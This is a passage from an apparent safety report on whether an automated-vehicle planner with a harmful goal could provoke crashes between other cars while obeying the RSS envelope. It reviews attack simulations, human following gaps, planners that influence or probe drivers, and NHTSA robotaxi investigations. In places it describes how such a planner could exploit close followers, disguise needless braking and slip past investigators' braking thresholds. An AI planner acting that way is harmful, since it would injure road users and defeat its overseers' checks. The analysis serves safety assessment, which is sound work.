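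Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, study an attacker that uses only its own driving. It leads a line of cars on adaptive cruise control, a system that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If $d_{i,i+1}$ is the distance between car $i$ and the next one back, and the attacker is car 0, the attacker succeeds when

$$d_{i,i+1}(t)\le d_{\text{safe}}\ \text{ for some } t \text{ and some } i\ge 1,\qquad d_{0,1}(t)>d_{\text{safe}}\ \text{ for all } t$$

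A third-party collision in a line of traffic is formally defined as one in which two other cars come closer to each other than $d_{\text{safe}}$, which counts as a crash, while the car directly behind the attacker never gets that close to the attacker. The group's earlier attackers followed a fixed pattern, such as stopping and starting. In *D4+*, the attacker can choose any level of braking or acceleration at every step, and the search found successful manoeuvres that the fixed patterns had missed.

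In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) use the same definition and measure how often such attacks succeed. They compare an attacker trained by reinforcement learning with the cross-entropy method, which samples manoeuvres from a template and gradually concentrates on those that work. The figures are averages over four repetitions.

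| Setting | Successful attacks per 1,000 runs, cross-entropy | Successful attacks per 1,000 runs, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lane line of cars | 528 | 104 |
| Multi-lane highway | 118 | 155 |

These success rates are far higher than those of Zhang and colleagues, and every success is a crash between other cars. The simple template worked best in a single lane, but the trained attacker did better on the multi-lane highway, where the followers could also change lanes. Its driving there was on average very close to that of a non-hostile driver on the features Chang and colleagues measured, including how often it accelerated or steered hard. This suggests that such an attacker could be hard to recognise from its driving style, although the measure varied a lot between repetitions.

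Neither experiment applied RSS. In a single lane with no car ahead of the attacker, RSS would restrict little except how hard the attacker brakes. If the simulated brakes cannot exceed $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, an attacker that stays in its lane could make all the same speed changes under an RSS envelope that omits rule 5. The strict reading of rule 5 would add a duty only towards the car directly behind.

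These attacks were easier because the followers' cruise control in *D4+* tries to keep the same distance from the car ahead at every speed, whereas the RSS safe distance grows with speed. The utopia result implies that a line of cars that all obeyed RSS would not have crashed, whatever lawful pattern the attacker chose. The success rates therefore apply to one type of follower and would change with its settings.

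### A hostile planner beneath a full RSS envelope

None of these attackers had to obey the whole of RSS. The table shows what a complete envelope would have added in each case.

| Attacker | Limits in the experiment | Limits that RSS would add |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Penalty if responsible at the last moment before a crash | Safe distances and proper responses at all times |
| Xiao and colleagues (CARS) | Physically plausible motion | All RSS limits |
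| Capito and colleagues | Allowed ranges of speed, acceleration and position | Safe lateral distance when moving in front of the victim |
| Song and colleagues (ACERO) | Seven constraints, including a limit on hard braking | Following distances that allow for sudden braking ahead |
| Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues (*D4+*) | No reversing, no contact with the follower | A limit on maximum braking |

These results are also hard to apply to human drivers, because nearly all the victims were automated planners, cruise-control systems or simple models of drivers. Capito and colleagues also let people drive the victim in a simulator, and the attacker provoked near-collisions, but the paper gives no count of them. A planner can fail because of a flaw that no person shares, as openpilot did at the bend, and people can be distracted or panic in ways that these programs do not.

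A direct test would run two planners in the same traffic under the same RSS envelope, one with an ordinary goal and one with a hostile goal. The difference in total injury and damage, including crashes that do not touch the ego vehicle, would show how much harm the envelope still lets a planner cause. The simulators described here already have most of the necessary parts. The hardest choice would be how to model the drivers following behind, because the result would depend largely on their gaps and reaction times. These values would have to come from measurements of real drivers.

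## How human drivers follow and react to automated vehicles

A planner can provoke a collision only if other drivers leave too little margin and its driving can change what they do. Drone footage of motorways provides good measurements of those margins. There is less evidence that a planner can influence other drivers, and it comes mostly from simulators, where the planner's objective was to make people yield or change lanes, not to crash.

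### How closely people follow

Traffic researchers usually measure the time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed. For two cars at the same speed $v$, an RSS safe distance can be converted into a time gap, but the result depends heavily on the parameters. In the most lenient case, both cars brake equally hard and the rear car does not accelerate during its response time $\rho$. The braking distances then cancel, so the safe distance is $\rho v$ and the required time gap is $\rho$. If the rear car may brake more weakly than the front car, the safe distance also includes a term that grows with the square of the speed.

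*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) identifies dangerous moments in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, by checking which cars come closer than the RSS distance. It uses a minimum braking rate of 6 m/s², which makes that distance roughly match the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, equivalent to 1.8 seconds. Hasuo's sample values and those in the braking examples require longer gaps, and using Intel's figure of about 2 seconds for a human driver's response time would lengthen them further.

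Three sets of measurements give an idea of how often, or by how much, drivers fall short:

- Lich, Schlender and colleagues, in *Adaptive Distance Control*, a study by the car-parts supplier Bosch, took the shortest time gap of each of 89,139 cars in highD.
- UDV's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), from the accident research body of the German insurers, measured the gaps in each lane at accident black spots and comparison sites.
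- *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked drivers in Waymo's open recordings of US traffic against a three-second rule.

The table sets these measurements beside the RSS distances for two cars at 25 m/s.

| RSS parameters | Safe distance | Time gap | Nearest measurement of drivers below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 0.6 s, no acceleration, equal braking | 15 m | 0.6 s | About 1 car in 12 (Lich and colleagues) |
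| Response 1 s, no acceleration, equal braking | 25 m | 1.0 s | About 1 car in 4 (Lich and colleagues) |
| Response 0.6 s, acceleration 5 m/s², braking 6 and 8 m/s² | 42 m | 1.7 s | None |
| Response 0.3 s, acceleration 2 m/s², braking 4 and 8 m/s² | 50 m | 2.0 s | 23% of gaps in the right lane and over 60% in the left, on two-lane carriageways (UDV) |
| Response 1 s, acceleration 2 m/s², braking 4 and 8 m/s² | 78 m | 3.1 s | No share; drivers bent a 3-second rule by about 10% on average (*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*) |
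| Response 2 s, acceleration 2 m/s², braking 4 and 8 m/s² | 120 m | 4.8 s | None |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because Lich and colleagues count cars that came that close at least once, UDV counts gaps, the 10% is an average shortfall, and the recorded speeds varied. The last column is a rough guide to RSS compliance, but it suggests that a substantial minority of drivers would break the most lenient version of the rule, and that in a busy left lane most would break a moderate one. Lich and colleagues also found that the share of cars that came closer than the threshold rises steeply once the threshold passes about half a second, so small changes to the parameters would change whether many drivers comply.

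A different way of counting gives much lower figures. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that drivers at a German merge kept less than a safe distance about 8% of the time, assuming a reaction time of 1 second. An earlier analysis that left out the reaction time found far fewer violations. About one in four lane changes in both Germany and China left too little room for the car behind.

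More cautious RSS parameters make the ego vehicle keep farther from the car ahead, but they also mean that more of the drivers behind it are following too closely and would be responsible if they hit it. If the required distance were 120 metres, this would include most drivers in moderately heavy traffic. According to Lich and colleagues, German motorway drivers face a penalty only for following at less than 0.9 seconds, so a driver 1.5 seconds behind the ego vehicle may be driving legally and still be responsible for a collision under RSS.

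The critical gap for a provoked collision is the one below which a crash becomes physically unavoidable. The attentive driver in the braking example needed 38 metres, or 1.5 seconds, when the ego vehicle braked at 8 m/s². Average gaps on US highways are slightly shorter. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) gives a mean of 1.42 seconds on highways and 2.07 seconds on local roads. *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, by Beigi, Li and colleagues, reports 1.46 seconds from a driver model fitted to 59 cars on US freeways. With a gap of 0.6 seconds, the same attentive driver would hit an ego vehicle that braked at little more than 5 m/s².

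How closely drivers follow varies with the lane, the traffic and the vehicle ahead. On three-lane carriageways, UDV found gaps under 2 seconds in 43% to 52% of cases in the left lane and 26% in the right. The share rose as traffic got heavier. In fairly light traffic, cars followed another car with a gap of less than 2 seconds in about 30% of cases, but followed a truck that closely in only about 20%.

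UDV's accident data also suggest that close followers can crash without a dramatic manoeuvre ahead. Of 300 police descriptions of accidents linked to short gaps, over half mentioned heavy or disrupted traffic, 13% mentioned inattention, and only 4% mentioned emergency braking. These descriptions may leave details out, but the pattern fits the simulated attacks by Song and colleagues, which worked without hard braking.

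### Gaps around automated vehicles

Most field studies find that people follow automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews several of these studies, including a test in which people followed an automated Chevrolet Bolt at shorter gaps and felt more comfortable doing so. In a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, drivers also followed more closely and accepted smaller gaps. The researchers attributed this to drivers exploiting the automated vehicle's defensive driving.

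However, the way the vehicle drives may not be the main cause of the follower's response. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) lists a field experiment in which the response depended on the follower's trust in automated vehicles and not on what the vehicle did. If that is right, followers would already trust a vehicle with a misdirected planner because of the reputation of well-behaved vehicles that looked the same.

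*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such averages can mislead. The study put 63 drivers, recruited through a university, in a motorway simulator and raised the share of automated trucks in the traffic from 20% to 80%. The share of following time spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. It fell because drivers were behind a truck for 48% of the time instead of 8%, and people in this experiment left trucks more room. They had not changed how they followed any given type of vehicle, so the drop is not evidence that automation made them more careful. Field studies that compare automated with human-driven lead vehicles could mislead in the same way if the two groups differ in size or speed.

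The largest recent dataset covers human drivers cutting in ahead of automated vehicles. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cases from Waymo's recordings in which a human driver cut in ahead of the Waymo vehicle with 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.6 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.6 metres ahead of human drivers. The difference persisted in cases with similar speeds, at 7.5 against 9.3 metres. The effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the shortest gaps, under 5 metres, were rarer ahead of the Waymo (9% against 14%).

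Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a vehicle they expect to give way. They note that drivers cutting in front of the Waymo were travelling about 7 km/h faster than it was, compared with 4 km/h faster for human targets. But a car that enters faster also pulls away, so the short gap is less dangerous than it looks. Cut-ins matter for provoked collisions because the automated vehicle may have to brake in front of the traffic behind it. RSS sets only a minimum and a maximum for that braking, so a planner could brake harder than necessary and the cut-in would always provide an innocent explanation.

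There is little evidence that people react faster behind automated vehicles, though faster reactions would make shorter gaps matter less. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* gives response times of 0.8 to 1.2 seconds for a tested cruise-control system and describes them as comparable to those of human drivers. These times are about half of Intel's figure. At 25 m/s, each extra second of reaction time adds 25 metres to the gap a follower needs. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) compares how strongly the first follower amplifies the leader's speed changes and suggests that people may find a human leader easier to anticipate, but its data included few automated vehicles. Reviews of earlier work disagree on whether people drive more or less steadily behind automated vehicles.

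### Planning around another driver's reaction

Short following gaps give a planner an opportunity to provoke a collision. Whether it could also steer drivers into a mistake is a separate question. Research on influencing drivers began with a benign problem, which is that a planner that treats other cars as moving obstacles can wait at a busy merge forever. Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan proposed in 2016 that the planner should instead predict how a human driver will respond to each possible action and choose accordingly. Their simulated car edged into a lane to make the driver there yield, and backed up slightly at a junction to encourage a hesitant driver to go first.

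Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, set out the usual mathematics. The encounter is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. If $R_R$ is the robot's total reward, $R_H$ the human's, and $u_R$ and $u_H$ are their sequences of actions, the robot solves

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}\,R_R\big(u_R,\,u_H^*(u_R)\big),\qquad u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}\,R_H(u_R,u_H)$$

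In the first expression, the robot chooses its action, taking into account how it expects the person to reply. The second expression models the person as picking the best reply to whatever the robot does.

In their driving experiment, the automated car's goal was already mildly hostile. At each moment its reward was

$$r_R=-v_H-10\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}]$$

where $v_H$ is the human's speed and the last term subtracts 10 points if the cars collide. The car thus gained by slowing the other driver down. It assumed that the human would lose 100 points in a collision, ten times its own penalty, and so would usually give way.

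The collision penalty is the only term that keeps this planner from seeking a crash, and a misdirected planner might lack it. Even without the penalty, a planner that relied on this model of the human driver would find very few crashes to provoke, because the modelled driver never makes a mistake and so avoids every avoidable collision. The planner would need a model of how people fail, including how long they take to notice a braking car and what they do when startled.

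### Probing and blocking

A planner can also learn about the individual driver behind it. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated an automated car on a two-lane highway with another car 100 metres behind, both travelling at 20 m/s. The following driver's desired speed was 25 m/s, but the automated car was not given this value. It started with 30 possible desired speeds and assigned each the same probability.

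The car alternated between 5 seconds of watching and 5 seconds of probing. While probing, it chose the actions whose predicted effect on the follower would most change its belief about the follower's desired speed, then updated that belief from the follower's actual response. After 50 seconds, its best estimate was 23.6 m/s. A car that only watched settled on 19.9 m/s, because it treated a driver stuck behind it as one content with its speed.

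The automated car then slowed down to block the follower, who moved into the other lane. Because the aim was to get fast drivers out of the slower lane, the car timed this so that the follower would reach the widest gap in the other lane. The method does not require the timing to be this considerate. The belief about a driver can also cover preferred following distance as well as speed.

RSS would probably allow the whole sequence. The automated car stays in its lane and slows gently, far ahead of the follower, and a driver who changes lanes is responsible for keeping a safe lateral distance. The result is weak evidence of how real people would react, because the "human" was a standard traffic model with fixed settings. A person might brake, flash the headlights or stay in the lane.

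### Influence over repeated encounters

Sagheb and colleagues tested 45 people online, who watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass, and another 10 who drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met the automated car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, and earned points for making progress and avoiding collisions.

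At first the online participants often yielded to the car, but by the last encounter they passed it significantly more often ($Z=-5.80$, $p<0.001$). The change was not significant at the roundabout, where participants had rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

In all three settings, the 10 drivers got farther along the road in their last encounter than in their first. Dividing the reported $t$ values by the square root of the number of drivers gives standardized effects of about 0.8 on the highway, 1.0 at the intersection and 1.8 at the roundabout. These effects are large, but they come from ten people and a comparison of single encounters. The drivers had practised to expert level beforehand, so it is less likely that they were merely getting better at the simulator, but the study had no comparison group driving beside a car that left them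 alone.

The researchers then looked for ways to keep the influence from fading. The most effective was to make the robot's intentions hard to infer. They adjusted its reward to favor actions that would leave people unsure whether it was trying to avoid collisions at all. Eleven people repeatedly crossed a room while a small drone flew across their path, 25 times with the ordinary controller and 25 times with the unpredictable one. The unpredictable drone sometimes gave way early and sometimes very late, and it spent significantly less time backing away from people. The statistical test treated hundreds of crossings by the same eleven people as separate observations, so it overstates the certainty. The ordinary drone's influence seemed to fade, but the decline was not statistically significant ($p=0.09$).

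A follow-up, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), gave the robot a model of how a person's strategy changes in response to its behaviour. It also added a study of 20 people in a driving simulator. Over more than 25 encounters, this robot maintained its influence better than earlier methods, which failed after the first few. This loss of influence is therefore a weakness of planners that assume people never change, not a dependable property of human drivers.

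### From yielding to crashing

Even if a robotaxi's influence on human drivers fades over repeated encounters, this is weak protection against provoked collisions, because a crash takes only one encounter and most drivers who meet a given robotaxi have not met it before. Drivers may also learn from other vehicles in the same fleet. They will perhaps keep their distance if those vehicles are aggressive, but the studies of following gaps suggest that they will follow more closely if the vehicles are gentle. A robotaxi that behaved well on nearly every trip would then have drivers close behind it when it behaved badly.

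The experiments also give cause for concern because participants learned to stop yielding and left it to the automated car to avoid the collision. That is sensible when the car's reward includes a collision penalty. With a misdirected planner, however, a driver who no longer slows for a merging car would have given up a safety margin, and would also be responsible for the crash if the merge respected the RSS distance.

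A planner also would not need to influence every driver. Chen and colleagues found that differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 77% of the variation in their main measures, so a planner that can tell drivers apart has a wide range to choose from. If one car in twelve comes within 0.6 seconds of the vehicle ahead, and successive followers are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of twenty followers will come that close. Population averages therefore understate the risk from a planner that can wait for such a driver.

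However, making people yield is very different from making them crash. Yielding is a deliberate choice that usually makes a collision less likely, and the participants risked points, not injury. None of these influence studies was designed to cause a collision. The closest experiment with human drivers is still the simulator test by Capito and colleagues.

People may also brake harder in an emergency than a planner would predict. Chen and colleagues cite a simulator study by Berghaus and colleagues (2021), who fitted four car-following models to each driver's routine driving and then startled the drivers with an emergency stop. All four models underestimated how hard people braked. A planner trained only on ordinary traffic would make the same error and predict some crashes that would not happen.

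## Two US investigations of robotaxis hit from behind

Robotaxis have already braked unnecessarily in front of people who then ran into them. The US regulator NHTSA investigated two operators over such crashes: Cruise (then General Motors' robotaxi unit) and Zoox (owned by Amazon). According to the files, software errors caused the braking, so these are not cases of a misdirected planner. But the files record what happened to people behind a robotaxi that stopped suddenly, and how a regulator judges such a crash when it doesn't start with the question of fault.

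NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for safety defects in vehicles already on the road. It starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which it can demand data from the manufacturer, and may then move to a deeper engineering analysis. Both robotaxi investigations began with crash reports that the companies had to file under a 2021 order. Both ended at the preliminary stage, after each company recalled its software.

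### Cruise

NHTSA's *Autonomous Driving System* (2022) describes the three crashes that led the agency to open the Cruise investigation on 12 December 2022. In each, a Cruise vehicle braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind, who then rear-ended it. The crashes injured two people. All three Cruise vehicles had a safety driver in the driver's seat.

The investigation took 20 months, and the agency also collected information from five other operators. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports the findings. Investigators analysed 7,632 hard-braking events, which they identified by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". They determined that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

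That is about one crash per 760 events, but the ratio is a poor guide to the danger of a needless stop because the 7,632 events include stops the cars had good reason to make. If all ten crashes followed needless braking, the risk per needless stop was higher, but nobody has published how much higher.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three causes for the unexpected braking, all in situations where a vehicle or cyclist suddenly came up close behind. The software could wrongly predict the follower's path, the sensors could lose precision because the follower was so near, or the software could react incorrectly to a supposed risk ahead that was unrelated to the follower.

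These causes complicate the proposals for protecting followers, several of which need the ego vehicle to track the people behind it and predict what they will do. Cruise's cars did this, and errors in the tracking and prediction set off the braking. A cap on unnecessary braking would be less vulnerable to such errors, since the vehicle would only need to detect that someone is behind it. But a cap would not have helped with false alarms about what was ahead, because the software had classed that braking as necessary.

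The recall covered Cruise's entire US fleet of 1,194 vehicles and all software from before 14 May 2024. Insurance Journal reports that the company had stopped driving in October 2023, after one of its robotaxis struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Cruise had already installed the remedy, a set of updates that improved perception, prediction and planning. In July 2024 NHTSA asked for a recall so that it could close the investigation.

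Cruise filed one but said it disagreed with the agency's conclusion. It had presented data in which its rate of unexpected braking was "much lower than a human driver". It also counted eight possibly related collisions between June 2021 and October 2023, while NHTSA counted ten. Neither document explains the difference.

Cruise may be right about human drivers, but it gives no rates in the recall report and does not name the datasets it used. A low rate is a good argument about the fleet as it was, but a different planner could brake needlessly far more often in the same cars.

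### Zoox

Two crashes four days apart led NHTSA to open the Zoox investigation on 10 May 2024. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), each involved a Toyota Highlander fitted with Zoox's driving system. In both cases the car braked suddenly in daylight, and a motorcyclist ran into the back of it and suffered minor injuries.

Zoox describes the riders' actions in the chronology it filed with its recall. In Las Vegas on 24 April, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, while the Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco on 28 April, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. Both cars had a safety driver.

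The recall covers a separate software fault for each kind of crash (Claims Journal, 2025). One could make the car brake harder than necessary when the traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. The car then brakes for one person and another person hits it. The other fault could occur when a motorcyclist or cyclist approached fast, in which case the rider who triggers the braking is also the one it endangers.

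NHTSA closed the case on 31 March 2025 and determined in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles. One of the four collisions did not have to be reported under the 2021 order, so crash reports alone would not have revealed it. NHTSA apparently learned of it from Zoox's answers to its questions.

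Like Cruise, Zoox did not accept that its vehicles had a defect. It told the agency that the situations were unlikely and the resulting crashes minor, so the risk was not unreasonable. It had taken interim measures the day after each April crash, and it updated the test cars in July 2024 and the driverless robotaxis in November. It reported no occurrences after 28 April, and none at any time involving the robotaxis.

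At least five of the 14 crashes in the two investigations happened with a safety driver on board. Neither company's recall filing mentions any of these drivers trying to intervene. A safety driver has very little time to recognize that sudden braking is needless and override it, so having one on board is probably weak protection against collisions provoked this way.

### The "contributed to" standard

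NHTSA explained its concern most fully in a letter to Zoox, *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024). It wrote that unexpected rapid braking may increase the risk of a crash, and that this risk is "particularly acute" for people behind the vehicle who cannot reasonably anticipate the braking or react to it. NHTSA wanted to know whether the braking made a crash more likely and whether it contributed to the collisions that followed. When it closed the two cases, the agency did not weigh the car's conduct against that of the rider or driver behind.

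The verdict on such crashes would be very different under RSS. NHTSA's summaries give no speeds or gaps, so the following example is invented and uses the parameters of the braking examples. A car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and a motorcyclist 10 metres behind it approaches at 15 m/s without slowing down. The RSS safe distance at these speeds is 46 metres, so a rider who overtakes within the lane breaks the limits long before drawing level.

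| Braking by the car | Time the rider has to move aside |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 s |
| 4 m/s² | 1.3 s |
| 8 m/s² | 1.1 s |

At 8 m/s², a rider who takes a second to react has almost no time left to steer. Under RSS, the rider would be responsible for a collision in any of the three rows, as long as the car kept to its line.

NHTSA and RSS differ on what a following driver should expect. NHTSA accepts that people may be unable to foresee a sudden stop that nothing on the road explains, and it treats that as a problem with the vehicle that brakes.

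The agency's standard also has weaknesses. The agency did not define "contributed" in either case or publish its reasoning for each crash. Read loosely, the word would cover almost any car that someone runs into. The further idea that the braking was unnecessary narrows it, but the published record on that point depends largely on the companies' own descriptions of their software. The standard has also never been seriously contested, since both companies disputed that there was a defect but then agreed to recall software they had already replaced.

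The letter to Zoox shows how investigators look for unnecessary braking. NHTSA asked how many times the system had braked at more than 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), and for details of every collision that followed rapid braking for a road user whose front edge was not ahead of the Zoox vehicle's front edge. For each collision, Zoox had to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before it, the paths the software had predicted for other road users, and the software's confidence in those predictions. The agency also asked what warning people outside the vehicle would have had, and whether the vehicle had labels identifying it to them as automated.

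Some of this would help against a misdirected planner. The 0.4 g threshold is about half the 8 m/s² that RSS permits in the braking examples, and the count includes any braking above the threshold, whatever the planner's reasons. The 30-second timeline could expose a planner that first moved into a situation where it would have to brake hard.

Other parts would miss many cases. Capito and colleagues' simulated attacker could not plan to brake harder than 1.7 m/s², so it would never have reached the threshold. The test of who was ahead would exclude stops for an imaginary hazard in front, one of the causes Cruise named, and stops for nobody at all. The letter covers braking that "resulted in contact with another road user", which most naturally means contact with the Zoox vehicle. On that reading, it excludes a crash between two cars farther back.

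The two investigations concern errors, which are easier to find than a harmful goal would be. Cruise's and Zoox's faults recurred in recognisable circumstances, so engineers could identify them and change the software. A planner that sought collisions could vary the circumstances, or brake only when a cyclist beside the car made braking look justified. The crashes show that braking hard in lane for no good reason, which RSS permits, can injure people. The numbers are too small to show how often a needless stop leads to a crash, and because neither file mentions RSS, the crashes are not evidence of how an RSS envelope performs in traffic.

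### Stationary robotaxis and later cases

The Cruise investigation also covered vehicles that stopped in the road and could not move. NHTSA warned when it opened the case that other drivers might swerve around these vehicles into oncoming traffic or bike lanes, which could cause third-party collisions. It later found that none of the stoppages it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. NHTSA concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the vehicle stops and how easily others can see it, for example by its hazard lights.

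A larger failure in China had a worse outcome. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that at least 100 robotaxis of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and that police attributed this to a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation. Some stopped in fast lanes or on elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports several rear-end collisions but no injuries.

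According to ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026), one driver hit a robotaxi that had stopped suddenly on an elevated road, and the authorities ruled that liability was shared. This account rests on the driver's own report. If it is accurate, the ruling departs from RSS, which would normally hold the driver behind solely responsible. Baidu had built Intel's RSS library into its open Apollo platform, but the Wuhan robotaxis may not have used it.

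Two Tesla drivers died in separate crashes in October 2025 after their cars had stopped on freeways in Florida and Arizona. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* relays reporting that matched the crashes to company crash reports in which driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. There is no known official finding on why the cars stopped.

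The closest official cases since Zoox concern automatic emergency braking in vehicles with human drivers. In an engineering analysis of Daimler trucks that braked with no apparent obstruction ahead, NHTSA counts 347 incidents and 24 crashes, 13 of which caused injuries. That is about one crash for every 14 incidents, a far higher rate than in the Cruise data. But the Daimler figures come from reports of suspected false braking, and drivers are more likely to report a false stop that ends in a crash. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles because a fault in the front-camera software could activate the brakes unexpectedly. NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) links four rear-end crashes to the problem.

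Recent official action on robotaxis has mostly concerned other behaviour. NHTSA opened an investigation of the operator Avride over 16 crashes in which its vehicles changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid something in the road. California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 because the company's cars kept entering construction zones, and Waymo says the incidents the state cited caused no collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Only one of the ten investigations NHTSA opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026 concerns robotaxis, and it is about Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses.

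There is no known official finding from 2025 or 2026 that an automated vehicle's sudden braking caused a multi-car crash. This is only weak evidence that no such crash occurred, because an operator may never learn that two cars collided some way behind its vehicle.

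## Crash statistics with and without fault

NHTSA confirmed the needless braking at Cruise and Zoox by examining particular crashes. A fleet's overall crash record might also show that its vehicles provoke collisions, even if no single crash looked suspicious, depending on which crashes it includes. Some comparisons of robotaxis with human drivers count every crash a robotaxi is in, whoever caused it. Others count liability claims, which largely follow fault, so a fleet could provoke more collisions without its claims record getting worse.

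### Every crash, whoever caused it

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. They read the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Waymo vehicles with no driver had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. The human drivers in the comparison group drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. Both sets of figures exclude freeways.

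| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| T-bone or angled impact | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The two rear-end rows cover two-vehicle crashes. Each crash has one vehicle in front and one behind, so the human rates in the two rows are equal. Waymo vehicles almost never ran into the vehicle ahead, but other vehicles ran into them from behind at a rate only 40% lower than the human rate, and the interval for that reduction just includes zero.

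Waymo publishes a larger comparison, which also counts crashes regardless of fault. By June 2026 its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is 82% fewer; allowing for chance variation in the roughly 182 crashes, the reduction would be between 79% and 85%. The method comes from peer-reviewed work, most recently *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. According to ScienceBlog, that study found a slight increase in hits from behind in Phoenix.

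Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is again smaller for front-to-rear crashes than overall. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the benchmark's 169. They make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the benchmark's. These totals include both crashes in which the Waymo vehicle hit the car ahead and crashes in which another car hit it from behind, and the reduction could be very different for each.

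*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage data and can include every company that reports to NHTSA. In rear-end crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag, driverless vehicles hit the car ahead 0.121 times for every time another car hit them from behind (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1.

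If Waymo's 88 crashes divide in the same proportion, other vehicles ran into a Waymo vehicle in about 78 of them. In half of the 169 benchmark crashes, about 85, the human-driven car would be the one hit from behind. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, the same calculation gives about 30 for Waymo and 29 for the benchmark. On this rough estimate, people run into the back of Waymo vehicles about as often as human-driven cars, and nearly all of the 48% reduction comes from Waymo vehicles rarely running into anyone else.

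This is not a sign of provocation. A careful car cannot do much about a distracted driver behind it, and most field studies find that people follow automated vehicles more closely. A fleet that provoked crashes on a large scale would have a rate clearly above the human one. Chance alone could mask an excess of perhaps 15% in the injury figures, and a larger one in the airbag figures because the count is smaller. Injury counts may also miss some of the problem, because 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles that Teoh and colleagues studied had no occupants who could be hurt.

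Jang's ratio would be a poor detector of provoked collisions on its own. Its denominator is the number of hits from behind, used as a stand-in for how much a vehicle is on the road. If a fleet provoked twice as many of these hits and otherwise drove the same way, its ratio would halve from 0.12 to 0.06, and the fleet would seem safer.

Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking would bias the ratio, and checks for this by comparing how often automated and human-driven vehicles were stationary when rear-ended. Automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of cases and human-driven ones in 65%, which Jang takes as no sign of the bias. But a lower stationary share is compatible with abrupt braking, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the follower hits it, as happened with the follower at 20 metres in the test of the "not at fault" rule.

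### Liability claims

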